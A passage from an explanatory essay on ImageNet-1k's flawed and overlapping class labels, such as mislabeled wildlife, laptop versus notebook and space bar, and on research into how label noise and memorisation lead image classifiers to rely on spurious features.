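Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for the "canoe" class mostly show canoes, along with many kayaks and some other boats, but the validation images show only kayaks. ImageNet-1k has no "kayak" class, so there is no better label for them. The researchers also tested OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. It recognised 48% of the validation images when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when they renamed it "kayak". Renaming the class wouldn't help a supervised classifier, because its classes are just numbered outputs, but it is still trained mostly on canoes and evaluated only on kayaks.

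Such a shift can look like a failure to generalise even if a model uses only core features. Suppose that 70% of the training images show canoes and 30% show kayaks, while the validation images show only kayaks. A classifier that uses the shape of the hull and recognises 95% of canoes and 70% of kayaks would get 87.5% right on new images with the training mix, but only 70% on the validation set. A classifier that relies on the water and the paddle and recognises 80% of either boat would do worse on the training mix but better on the validation set. Choosing between them by validation accuracy would therefore favour the classifier that uses spurious features.

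These percentages are invented, so they aren't evidence that the real validation set favours spurious features in general. Most classes don't have a shift this extreme. But validation accuracy is a poor guide to what a model has learned about "canoe", or about "planetarium" with its 34 pictures of one building.

### What ecologists found in the animal classes

Wild animals make up more than a quarter of ImageNet-1k's classes, where the problem is often a wrong label. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) recruited 20 specialists to check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 wildlife classes. Each specialist had at least graduate-level training in the relevant group of animals. They worked independently, with the majority deciding whether each label was correct and ties counting in favour of the label.

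They found that 12.3% of the wildlife images had the wrong label. These errors alone affect about 1,650 images, or 3.3% of the entire validation set. Birds had the lowest error rate, at 7%, and reptiles the highest, at 27%. In 16 classes at least half of the images were mislabeled, and in five of those at least 90% were. Because ties counted as correct, these numbers are more likely to be too low than too high.

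The errors have recognisable causes, as some of the classes show:

| Class | Wrong images | What they mostly show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets, nearly all indoors |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches, a different species |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
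| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

The labelling procedure explains most of this. A kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, so a search for the name would probably return both. Black-footed ferrets are rare and nocturnal, while domestic ferrets are common pets that people like to photograph. The workers who confirmed the images had no special knowledge of animals, and those who drew the boxes had no reason to notice mistakes, so a picture of a pet ferret could easily get an accurate box and the wrong label.

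Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four classes from the weasel family, with similar results. Only 44% of the validation images for "weasel" were correct, 32% for "polecat" and 2% for "black-footed ferret", which is one image out of 50. Luccioni and Rolnick also give 2% for "black-footed ferret" in their table, although their text mentions two correct images. For "mink", 68% were correct, but the expert found nearly all of the others too unclear to identify, so few were definitely wrong.

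Later relabelling projects have had less expertise in these classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) introduces new labels for 625 classes but leaves out most hard-to-distinguish wildlife, on the grounds that it is extremely difficult to annotate. Volkov and colleagues included it, but their seven annotators were not specialists and relied on online resources to identify species.

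Correctly labelled images can still represent a class poorly. All 50 "jay" images show jays, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. In five classes of fish, 61.6% of the images include people, often holding up their catch. Relabelling wouldn't fix either problem, because the labels are already correct.

### What a model can learn from a class that follows two rules

A supervised classifier can learn a consistent rule even when most of a class's labels are wrong. If 92% of the "kit fox" images show the young of other foxes, the label is applied fairly consistently, but to young foxes rather than to kit foxes. A classifier can learn to recognise young foxes, and it will score well on the validation set if the training images have the same fault. It will fail on adult kit foxes, but ImageNet's validation set has too few of them to show this.

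A class that is about half right is harder to learn, because its images follow two rules at once. A classifier has several ways of dealing with this:

- It can learn both. Nothing prevents a neural network from giving the answer "canoe" for two kinds of boat, and since "kayak" isn't a class, this costs it nothing.
- It can learn the more common kind and get the other wrong. This is likely if the other kind resembles a class of its own, as with the tigers in "tiger cat", a class that WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of "tiger cat", it classified 23.8% of them as tigers, which they take as an estimate of how many are. It also recognised 99.2% of the images in the "tiger" class, so the estimate is probably about right. With some 1,300 training images in each class, a model would encounter about four tigers labelled "tiger"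 for each one labelled "tiger cat", and it would do best to answer "tiger" every time.
- It can learn whatever the two kinds have in common, which may be the background.

The "leaf beetle" class shows how inconsistent labels could lead a classifier to rely on the background. Biologists use the name for one family of beetles, but many of the images seem to have been labelled as if it meant any beetle on a leaf. Leaves are very common in both the correct and the wrong images. By the biological definition the leaf is a spurious feature, but it may well be the reason about half of the images have this label. Many of the wrong images show ladybugs, which have their own ImageNet class, so the insect alone doesn't determine which of the two labels a picture of a ladybug has. If ladybugs labelled "leaf beetle" are on leaves more often than those labelled "ladybug", a classifier can improve its score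 by using the leaf.

Domestic ferrets pose a similar problem across three classes. ImageNet has no class for them, and by the percentages that Kisel and colleagues report, the validation set has about 40 labelled "black-footed ferret", 20 labelled "polecat" and 5 labelled "weasel". A model that recognised domestic ferrets perfectly would do best to answer "black-footed ferret" each time, and would be right for 62% of these images. To do better, it would have to use a feature that varies with the label. The setting could be one such feature, because the ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" are nearly all indoors. Whether it helps depends on how many of the others were photographed outdoors.

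These explanations describe what a model could learn, but neither audit trained a classifier to test them. Kang and colleagues' scores offer a rough check. If wrong labels regularly pushed models towards the background, we might expect some of the worst-labelled animals to be among the classes with the highest M-TSI. None of the ten wildlife classes with the most errors is in the top ten for any of the three models, on either the correct or the missed images. A moderate effect could still exist, since the lists cover only the extremes of 1,000 classes. But the result fits the pattern in "kit fox" and "goldfinch", where the label names the wrong animal but a model can still learn the label from the animal in the picture.

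## Classes that are nearly identical

The labels "canoe" and "leaf beetle" each cover different things. ImageNet-1k also has the opposite fault, where the same thing could have either of two labels. In some of these cases, something visible in the photographs separates the two classes, and a classifier can in principle learn it. In the others, the classifier has to guess or use some incidental difference between the two sets of photographs, and training rewards it for using that difference.

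### Two names for one thing

ImageNet-1k has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in one's lap, and a notebook as a small, compact portable computer. When Kisel and colleagues asked language models about the difference, the answer was that laptops used to be larger and more powerful, but that people now use the two words interchangeably. Screen size may once have been a clue, but nothing in a photograph reliably separates the classes.

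WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the ImageNet class ended up as a second class of sunglasses, so nothing separates it from "sunglasses". Something similar seems to have happened to "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". WordNet defines the first as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the second as a woman's one-piece bathing suit, so covered legs should distinguish them. But when Tsipras and colleagues tested this pair, annotators often accepted both names for the same photograph.

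### One class inside another

Every bathtub is also a "tub", and any elephant with tusks is a "tusker" as well as an "African elephant" or an "Indian elephant". Features that distinguish the narrower class, such as the African elephant's large ears, don't make the broader label wrong. A picture has a single correct label only if it fits the broader class but not the narrower one, as a picture of a wooden vat does.

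"Missile" and "projectile" also overlap. In ordinary speech, a missile is a kind of projectile, and ImageNet's official class list gives "projectile" the full name "projectile, missile". The classes would be distinct if "projectile" contained only unpowered weapons, such as shells, because a missile has an engine. Tsipras and colleagues show a photograph labelled "projectile" that could just as well be labelled "missile".

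The cat and weasel classes are harder to separate. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. According to Kisel and colleagues, most dictionaries treat the tiger cat as a kind of tabby. They also point out that WordNet's definition of "weasel", a small carnivore with short legs and a long body and neck, could cover the mink, the polecat and the black-footed ferret, which all have their own classes.

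### A part and its whole

Nearly every photograph of a sports car also shows a wheel, so it fits both "sports car" and "car wheel", while a close-up of a wheel fits only "car wheel". The same is true of "airliner" and "wing", and of "table lamp" and "lampshade".

Sometimes an image doesn't show whether an object is the whole or only a part. ImageNet-1k has the classes "breastplate" and "cuirass", a piece of armour made of a breastplate and a backplate. A photograph taken from the front can't show whether there is a backplate.

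Other classes aren't parts of each other but usually occur together, such as "sea anemone" and "anemone fish". The fish also appears in some "sea anemone" pictures, so its presence doesn't distinguish the two classes. When both are present, both labels are correct, and the image's label depends on which search found it.

### Different things that look alike

In the last group, the classes have distinct meanings and a photograph normally has only one right answer. The difficulty is that the feature that determines the answer may be small or out of sight:

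| Pair | What separates them | When a photograph may not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Green snake, garter snake | Plain green back or lengthwise stripes | Poor light, or a mostly hidden snake |
| Horned viper, sidewinder | The rattle on the sidewinder's tail | The tail is buried in sand |
| Red fox, kit fox | White or black tip of the tail | Only the head is in the picture |
| Kuvasz, Great Pyrenees | Double dewclaws on the hind legs of the Great Pyrenees | Almost always, because of the fur |
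| Typewriter keyboard, computer keyboard | Type bars and a carriage, or keys such as "Ctrl" | A close-up of a few letter keys |

Some of these classes share a name, which makes mistakes more likely. In the official list, "grass snake" is a synonym of both "green snake" and "garter snake", and "sand viper" is a name for both the hognose snake and the horned viper. The ImageNet team searched for every synonym, so a search for "grass snake" could have supplied candidates for either class. It would probably also have returned the common European grass snake, which has no class.

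### The keyboard group

Kang and colleagues give "typewriter", "computer keyboard" and "typewriter keyboard" as examples of different ImageNet classes with very similar objects and backgrounds. The official list has no class called "typewriter". It has the other two and "space bar", which appears in the paper's illustration of the problem.

The correction matters because it changes what kind of overlap this is. With no class for complete typewriters, a picture of one has to go under the name of a part, and there are two parts to choose from. Several other classes also include a keyboard:

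| The photograph shows | Classes that fit |
|---|---|
| A computer keyboard | Computer keyboard, space bar |
| An open laptop | Laptop, notebook, computer keyboard, space bar |
| A complete typewriter | Typewriter keyboard, space bar |
| A close-up of a space bar | Space bar, and a keyboard class if enough of the keyboard is visible |

Most photographs show enough to tell a computer keyboard from a typewriter keyboard. Electric typewriters with plastic keys are harder to identify, but even they usually have a carriage or a slot for paper. The class "space bar" can't be distinguished from either keyboard class in this way, because almost every keyboard has a space bar. The only clue is how the photographer framed the picture, which isn't part of the definition of a space bar.

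The evidence also suggests that the space bar is the main problem. Tsipras and colleagues list "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" among the pairs of classes that often appear in the same image and on which models do poorly. The 20 pairs of easily confused classes they display don't include the two kinds of keyboard. Kang and colleagues may be right that the two kinds of keyboard also overlap, but they don't report how often models mistake one for the other.

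This also helps explain why "space bar" has such a high M-TSI, which means that the most influential patch tends to lie outside the box. The bar is evidence of a keyboard, but it doesn't help distinguish "space bar" from "typewriter keyboard", because photographs in both classes contain it. A model that tells them apart more accurately than chance must be using something else. The high score therefore probably reflects a spurious feature, though the class list makes relying on one almost unavoidable.

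### How many classes overlap

Kisel and colleagues compiled a list of 151 overlapping classes, in 48 groups of two to ten. They started with training labels from an earlier project, in which a large network called EfficientNet-L2 had relabelled the images. They clustered the classes on which this network had high error rates, then reviewed the clusters by hand.

They sort the groups into near synonyms, subsets, parts of a larger object, and things that mostly occur together. Some groups belong to more than one category. No category covers distinct things that merely look alike, so 151 isn't a count of all near-identical classes. The method could also miss pairs that a network separates by an incidental difference, because the network's error rate on them would be low. Those pairs matter most for the claim about spurious features.

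Kisel and colleagues used the vision-language model OpenCLIP to test how the overlap affects accuracy. On the validation set, it correctly classified 73.5% of the images in the 151 classes and 86.6% of those in the others. If it had also reached 86.6% on the 151 classes, its overall accuracy would have been about two points higher. Some of the gap was to be expected, since the researchers had picked classes that were already difficult for another model.

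The organisers seem to have removed duplicate pictures within a class but not across classes. As a result, 797 validation images also occur in the training set under a different label, and nothing in such an image can determine which label is right. Many of these pictures may simply contain two objects, so they aren't all cases of near-identical classes.

Kisel and colleagues recalculated the accuracy of two models without these images. The change implies that OpenCLIP had matched the validation label on about 44% of them, and EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, on only about 27%. The difference makes sense because EfficientNetV2 had trained on the same pictures with the other label, so its low score on them suggests that it learned its training labels well.

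### What annotators accepted and models could separate

In their 2020 study, Tsipras and colleagues used the relabelling procedure already described, in which annotators first answer yes-or-no questions and then choose between labels. In the first round, nine annotators looked at each grid of 48 images and ticked those that contained a given class. An image's selection frequency for a class is the share of annotators who ticked it, so an image can have a high selection frequency for several classes.

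Each grid included at least five control images, taken from the validation images that already had the label in question. The researchers discarded an annotator's work on a grid if the annotator missed more than 60% of the controls. This catches careless annotators, but it would also have excluded a careful one who followed WordNet's definition of "sunglass" and refused to tick any sunglasses.

In the second round, annotators also identified the main object, and they treated a part and its whole as separate objects. Of the 10,000 images, 7,844 contained one object, 1,562 contained two and 594 contained three or more. Models' top-1 accuracy was at least ten points lower on the images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the image instead of only the official one.

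The researchers also looked for pairs of classes where annotators often accepted both labels for images of either class. They divided these pairs by how well EfficientNet-B7, one of the best models at the time, did on them, and displayed ten pairs from each side:

| Higher accuracy (74.2% on average) | Lower accuracy (42.6% on average) |
|---|---|
| Kuvasz, Great Pyrenees | Laptop, notebook |
| Volcano, alp | Maillot, tank suit |
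| Tabby, tiger cat | Monitor, screen |
| Wire-haired fox terrier, Lakeland terrier | Sunglass, sunglasses |
| Dhole, red fox | Missile, projectile |
| Irish wolfhound, Scottish deerhound | Bathtub, tub |
| Guenon, titi | Corn, ear |
| Egyptian cat, tiger cat | Pitcher, water jug |
| Eskimo dog, Siberian husky | Breastplate, cuirass |
| Red fox, kit fox | Water bottle, water jug |

EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.6% on ImageNet as a whole. A model that always recognised the right pair and then picked one of its two classes at random would score 50%, so 42.6% is very poor. Tsipras and colleagues also measured how well models chose between the two classes in each of the lower-accuracy pairs. None did much better than chance, and more accurate models were hardly better than less accurate ones.

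The pairs on the left are nearly all different species or breeds, while those on the right are mostly synonyms, broader and narrower terms, or parts and wholes. So models did badly mainly on pairs with no single correct answer. Annotators weren't wrong to accept both labels for these pairs, since a bathtub, for example, is also a tub.

Even on the left, the annotators' answers don't prove they couldn't see the difference. Someone who has never heard of a kuvasz may select a picture of one when asked about the Great Pyrenees, but might still notice a difference between the breeds if shown both side by side. Annotators confused the classes less when they had to choose, but they still matched the official label on only about 80% of the images.

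### Real differences or traces of the search

A classifier that separates two classes people mix up could be using traces of how the images were collected. Each class had its own search terms, which could lead to different websites, photographers and backgrounds. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* by Shirali and Hardt (2025) shows that the collection method can matter a great deal. They recreated ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images, and the new version looked distinctly unlike the original. But this doesn't show that two ImageNet classes have different traces, since the same team collected both by the same method.

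Alternatively, the model may have found a real difference that untrained annotators miss. Tsipras and colleagues raise the possibility of dataset bias mainly for images with several objects. In 650 of these, most annotators chose an object other than the labelled one as the main object, but models still predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For the pairs in the left-hand column, Tsipras and colleagues suggest only that the search results were clean enough for models to learn the distinction, which is compatible with a real difference.

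A real difference is the better explanation for most of the dogs and for the two monkeys. Breeders select for visible traits, and even if fur hides one such trait, the shape of the head or the texture of the coat may identify the breed. Tsipras and colleagues also found that people confused classes within a broad group, such as dogs, more than models did. They note that one can't expect non-experts to know all 24 terrier breeds in ImageNet. A model trained on over a thousand pictures of each breed has had many more examples to learn from.

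The difference between "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog, husky" is less clear. A search for "husky" would probably have returned many Siberian huskies. According to the official list, "Siberian husky" was also new in 2012, whereas "Eskimo dog" was already there. If the organisers collected the validation images for the two classes at different times, the images could differ in ways unrelated to the dogs. An expert would have to check the labels before anyone could tell how much of a model's success comes from recognising the breed.

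The traces are a better explanation for the red fox and the kit fox. The ecologists who checked the animal classes found that few of the "kit fox" validation images show kit foxes, and that most of the rest show young foxes of other species. A model therefore can't be separating these images from "red fox" mainly by the features of real kit foxes, but it could be separating them by age. Age is a visible property of the animal, but it would still be a spurious feature here, because being young isn't part of what defines a kit fox.

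A model might tell the tabby from the tiger cat by a core feature or by a spurious one. Kisel and colleagues report results on the training images which suggest that OpenCLIP doesn't distinguish between the two. Among the images that it assigned to either class, it chose "tiger cat" for 10% of those labelled "tabby" and 11% of those labelled "tiger cat". EfficientNet-B7, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, apparently did better, as this pair is in the higher-accuracy column. It may have learned to tell stripes from blotches, which would be a core feature by WordNet's definitions. It may also have learned something about the pictures that is unrelated to the coat. OpenCLIP's failure doesn't settle whether the coat is a usable feature, since OpenCLIP may not associate "tiger cat" with striped domestic cats.

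Laptops and notebooks seem to be the simplest case, because there is no real difference for a model to find, and the 2020 models were close to chance on pairs of this kind. If the image search had left strong and lasting traces in such classes, some of those models should have picked them up. But the models were tested on validation images, which the organisers collected later than the training images, so a model could have learned a trace that had disappeared by then.

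There is some evidence of such a trace in the training images. Kisel and colleagues report that, among the images OpenCLIP assigned to either "laptop" or "notebook", it chose "notebook" for 79% of those labelled "notebook" and 55% of those labelled "laptop". They describe this as not far from random guessing, but it amounts to about 62% accuracy if both classes count equally. With some 2,600 images in total, the 12 points above chance are very unlikely to be luck.

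OpenCLIP learned from captions, so it can't have learned this from ImageNet's labels. The most likely reason is that people on the web use the two words for slightly different pictures, and the ImageNet searches reproduced the difference. The difference could be the old distinction in size, or something incidental, such as more product photographs in one class and more living rooms in the other. Testing a model on the photographs with the computers cut out would help distinguish these explanations.

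## Why conflicting labels reward spurious features in training

Conflicting labels can push a classifier towards spurious features in two ways. If two classes contain the same objects, only an incidental difference can separate their images, and using it lowers the training loss. If the classes do differ but some labels are wrong, a classifier that relies on the core features has to memorise the wrong labels, which reduces the advantage of those features over a simpler spurious one. The first argument needs only some arithmetic, but the second relies on a theorem with strong assumptions and has little support from experiments on real photographs.

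### Two classes with the same core features

Suppose a classifier has narrowed a photograph down to "laptop" or "notebook", and the computer gives no further clue. Among all such photographs, a share *q* has the label "notebook". If the classifier gives "notebook" the probability *p* each time, its average loss is

*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier's predicted probability equals the true frequency of the label. When the classes are equally common, its best prediction is always 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and an accuracy of 50%.

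Now suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the "notebook" images have a plain white background, but only 40% of the "laptop" images do. With 100 images of each class, the counts are as follows:

| Background | Notebook | Laptop | Best probability for "notebook" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 40 | 64% | 0.655 |
| Other | 30 | 60 | 33% | 0.637 |

A classifier that outputs these two probabilities has an average loss of about 0.647 instead of 0.693. It predicts "notebook" for a white background and "laptop" otherwise, and gets 130 of the 200 images right, or 65%.

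Ordinary training reaches this solution. Only images with white backgrounds change the weight on "white background", each in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. At the start, every prediction is 50%, so these images all change the weight by the same amount. The 70 notebook images raise it and the 40 laptop images lower it, so the weight rises until the predictions match the true frequencies of 64% and 33%.

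If the frequencies swap at test time, so that 40% of notebooks and 70% of laptops have a white background, the same classifier gets 35% right. Its loss rises to about 0.835, which is higher than it would be if the classifier ignored the background and guessed.

A less informative feature can also reduce the loss. The reduction equals the mutual information between the feature and the label, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and is above zero whenever the feature is more common in one class than the other. Weak features can also be combined. Ten independent features that each appear in 55% of one class and 45% of the other would together allow an accuracy of about 62%.

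Using the background lowers the training loss because the core features don't determine the label. If they did, the loss could approach zero without the background.

OpenCLIP's slight success at separating the training images of real laptops and notebooks gives a rough idea of how large the reward is. A classifier that used whatever OpenCLIP responded to could lower its loss on this pair from 0.693 to about 0.660. This modest gain may not carry over to new images, since the 2020 models were close to chance on validation images from pairs of this kind.

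The harm may be limited. A network can use the background only to choose between "laptop" and "notebook" and still recognise a portable computer by its screen and keys. If the names are interchangeable, a wrong choice between them matters little outside the benchmark. The harm would be greater if the weight on white backgrounds also made "notebook" more likely for pictures of other objects on white backgrounds, such as printers. The loss on laptop and notebook images does not prevent this, although the loss on printer images would discourage it.

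### Wrong labels on classes that differ

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) study cases where the core features separate the classes but some labels are wrong. They assume that each label has the same probability *η* of being wrong, whatever the image shows.

With unlimited training data, such errors create no reason to use a spurious feature. Qiao and Low prove that if *η* is below one half, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1 − *η*, which it can do from the core features alone. Using a white background can't lower the cross-entropy further, because random errors are no more common on white backgrounds than on others. In the laptop example, the background did help, because it carried information about the label beyond what the classifier could get from the computer itself.

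When the number of images is limited, a large enough model can memorise them. Each photograph has unique details, such as the exact pattern of pixels in a corner, and the model can lower its training loss by using these details to reproduce a wrong label for that photograph.

Qiao and Low analyse this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Their setup has two classes and *n* training images, each with three kinds of feature. The core features separate the classes perfectly when every label is correct. The spurious features agree with the true class in a fraction *γ* of the images, with *γ* between 0.5 and 1. The rest are thousands of random features that are unrelated to the class but differ in every image, so they can be used to identify individual images.

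The classifier memorises an image by adding a small multiple of the image's fingerprint to its weights. Random fingerprints with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so this changes the answer for that image and hardly affects the others. But it makes the weights larger. Qiao and Low measure the size of the weights by the sum of their squares, and each memorised image adds about the same amount, *C*, to that sum.

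Many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly. Mathematicians had already proved that, for a linear classifier of this kind, gradient descent moves towards the one that separates the training images by the widest margin. This is also the setting with the smallest weights that keeps every image at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Training therefore favours solutions that need little weight in total, including the weight used for memorising.

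Qiao and Low compare two such solutions. One uses only the core features and memorises every image they get wrong, and the other does the same with the spurious features. The core solution has to memorise only the wrong labels, *nη* of them. The spurious solution has to memorise the images where the spurious feature disagrees with the label as given:

- correctly labelled images whose spurious feature points to the other class, a share (1 − *γ*)(1 − *η*)
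- wrongly labelled images whose spurious feature agrees with the true class, a share *γη*

The spurious solution always has more to memorise, and the difference between the two counts comes to *n*(1 − *γ*)(1 − 2*η*). It can still end up with the smaller weights, because a spurious feature is often simpler and needs less weight than the core features. According to the theorem, the spurious solution is smaller overall once

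(weight on core features) − (weight on spurious features) ≥ *n*(1 − *γ*)(1 − 2*η*)*C*,

with both weights measured as sums of squares. The left side is what the spurious solution saves by using a simpler feature, and the right side is what it pays for the extra memorising.

For 2,000 images and a spurious feature that agrees with the true class 90% of the time, the counts are:

| Wrong labels | Core solution memorises | Spurious solution memorises | Difference |
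|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 200 | 360 | 160 |
| 20% | 400 | 520 | 120 |
| 40% | 800 | 840 | 40 |

The difference shrinks because of the 200 images whose spurious feature points to the wrong class. Without noise, the core solution classifies all of them correctly and the spurious solution has to memorise all of them. With 20% noise, 40 of them have a wrong label that matches the spurious feature, so the core solution has to memorise those 40 and the spurious solution only the other 160. The remaining 1,800 images don't affect the difference, because both solutions have to memorise the same 360 wrong labels among them.

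Suppose that *C* is 1 and that the simpler feature saves 150. The spurious solution has smaller weights than the core solution only if this saving exceeds a threshold, which falls as label noise increases. Without noise the threshold is 200, so the core solution has the smaller weights. With 20% noise it drops to 120, and the spurious solution has the smaller weights instead. The switch happens at 12.5% noise, where the threshold equals the saving.

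Qiao and Low's theorem shows that the purely core solution doesn't have the smallest weights under this condition, so training won't end there. The theorem doesn't imply that training ends at the purely spurious solution either. Qiao and Low point out that a mixture of both kinds of feature would probably have even smaller weights.

### From simulated data to coloured digits

Qiao and Low first tested the prediction on artificial data that closely match the theorem. They used 1,000 training examples with five core features, five spurious ones and 3,000 random ones. The spurious features agreed with the true class in 99% of the examples. When no labels were wrong, the trained classifier was almost always right, even on examples whose spurious features pointed to the wrong class. As more labels were made wrong, errors on those examples rose much faster than errors on the rest. The purely spurious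 solution had the larger weights when no labels were wrong, but tended to have the smaller weights once enough were, as the theorem predicts.

The simulation is an extreme case, since only ten of the 1,000 examples have conflicting features. With 20% noise, the spurious solution has to memorise just six more examples than the core solution. Most real datasets have more counterexamples than this, though some pairs of ImageNet classes might not.

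The next test used photographs of handwritten digits. A small convolutional network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and colour predicted the class for 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other. In the test data it was right only 10% of the time, so a network that went by colour would do very badly. Qiao and Low compared ordinary training with several methods that use the division of the training data into parts, or "environments". The table shows accuracy on the test data, and how often the ordinary network reproduced the wrong labels in its training data:

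| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | Wrong labels reproduced (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.7% | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 26.6% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 53.7% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 74.5% |

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises a network if rescaling its outputs would improve the fit in any single environment. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments. Both discourage memorising, because memorising an image lowers the loss only in the environment that contains it. V-REx multiplies each environment's ordinary update by 1 + 2*λ*(*R* − *R̄*), where *R* is that environment's loss, *R̄* is the average loss across environments and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 100, the multiplier turns negative once an environment's loss is more than 0.005 below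 the average, and training then starts to undo what the network has memorised. With 25% noise, the IRM network reproduced only 26.8% of the wrong labels.

These results fit the theorem, but another mechanism may have contributed. It is unclear from the paper whether the colours follow the true class or the label after the noise. If they follow the label, at 25% noise the colour agrees with 85% of the training labels on average and the digit's shape with only 75%. Training would then reward the use of colour even with unlimited data, for the same reason as with the laptops. A network could also reproduce most of the wrong labels from the colour without memorising anything.

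### The tests on real photographs

Qiao and Low then added label noise to several photo datasets and used them to fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 5% of the training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the images show blond men.

The usual score for such data is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the network does worst. The most relevant versions are Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, in which the researchers divided the images into two environments that both keep the spurious correlation. In the standard versions, each of the four combinations was its own environment and ordinary training drew equally from them, so the spurious feature no longer predicted the class.

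| Dataset, wrong labels | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | IRM, worst group | V-REx, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+, 0% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds+, 10% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Waterbirds+, 25% | 55.7% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% |
| CelebA+, 0% | 91.9% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| CelebA+, 10% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| CelebA+, 25% | 60.3% | 55.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |

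No method is consistently best. V-REx does better than ordinary training on both datasets with 10% noise, but it does worse on CelebA+ with 25%. Mixup was usually the best method on four other collections, whose test photographs or drawings come from a different source than the training images. It blends pairs of training images and their labels, and has no special protection against memorising. Qiao and Low find no clear evidence that robustness to noise leads to better performance on real data.

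The averages in the table weaken the case further. If wrong labels made the network rely more on the background, accuracy should fall most in the worst group, and the gap between that group and the average should grow. On Waterbirds+ the gap is 8.8 points without noise, 8.9 with 10% noise and 5.3 with 25%. On CelebA+ it shrinks from 20.2 points to 10.8 and then 5.3. The noise lowered accuracy a lot, but it did so across all groups.

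This comparison is inconclusive. With two classes, scores near 50% leave little room for a gap. The researchers also chose which version of each network to report by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, which favours networks whose errors are spread evenly across groups. Still, none of these networks has a worst-group accuracy close to zero, as a network that relied mainly on the background would.

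Qiao and Low conjecture that the failure is less pronounced in practice than in theory, partly because a pretrained network needs fewer training steps and so has less time to memorise wrong labels. On Waterbirds+ with 25% noise, ordinary training reproduced 35.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 74.5% for the digits. Data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips the images, also makes memorising harder. And the theorem's condition may not hold, because a spurious feature isn't always simpler than the core one. For example, a person's gender may well be harder for a network to recognise than blond hair.

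*A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, by Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that the accuracy of such methods still drops significantly as noise increases. Their method gives more weight to images whose features lie close to a text description of the class. They report gains on several benchmarks. This suggests that information from outside the noisy labels can help, but it does not show that spurious features caused the drop in accuracy.

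### Memorising without noise, and noise without harm

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) later showed that memorisation can keep a linear classifier relying on a spurious feature even when all its training labels are correct. In the paper's example, cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal. The classifier learns the background first, then has to fit the exceptions, such as cows on sand. If the images have individual details to memorise, it memorises the exceptions and keeps using the background. Without such details, it can fit the exceptions only by switching to the animal, and it ends up generalising well. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for large training sets under their assumptions.

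So correctly labelled exceptions are enough to cause this kind of failure, even without wrong labels. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives related evidence from deep networks, where a small set of neurons is critical for memorising the exceptions. The networks do well on these exceptions in training, but poorly on new images of the same kind.

Memorising wrong labels can also be harmless. In a simple regression task with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues varied how much detail unique to each example the inputs contained. With little of it, the model learned the true curve and fitted the label noise with narrow spikes at the training points, which hardly affected its predictions elsewhere. With more, it learned the curve only partly and relied on the unique details instead.

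*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows when fitting wrong labels does cause harm. Normally, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of site was correlated with the region of the world, and they made half the labels wrong at random. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with better accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. The usual relationship held, but was weaker, among networks that hadn't fitted all the labels, for example because training stopped early. It also held when there was no label noise.

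The reason is similar to the one in the theorem. A model can't fit a wrong label using the core features, so it has to put weight on irrelevant features. If those features later change, the extra weight produces errors. Sanyal and colleagues found in simulations that more training data then made performance on unfamiliar data worse, because the number of wrong labels to fit grew with the dataset. Qiao and Low found that more data helped. The two results are compatible because the simulations test different changes. Qiao and Low change only the link between the spurious feature and the class, leaving the random features as they were, whereas Sanyal and colleagues shift the irrelevant features themselves, where the memorising model has put its extra weight.

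ImageNet models didn't show this reversed pattern on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. But those photographs were meant to reproduce the original distribution, so the result provides little evidence about larger changes in distribution.

### How well the theory fits ImageNet

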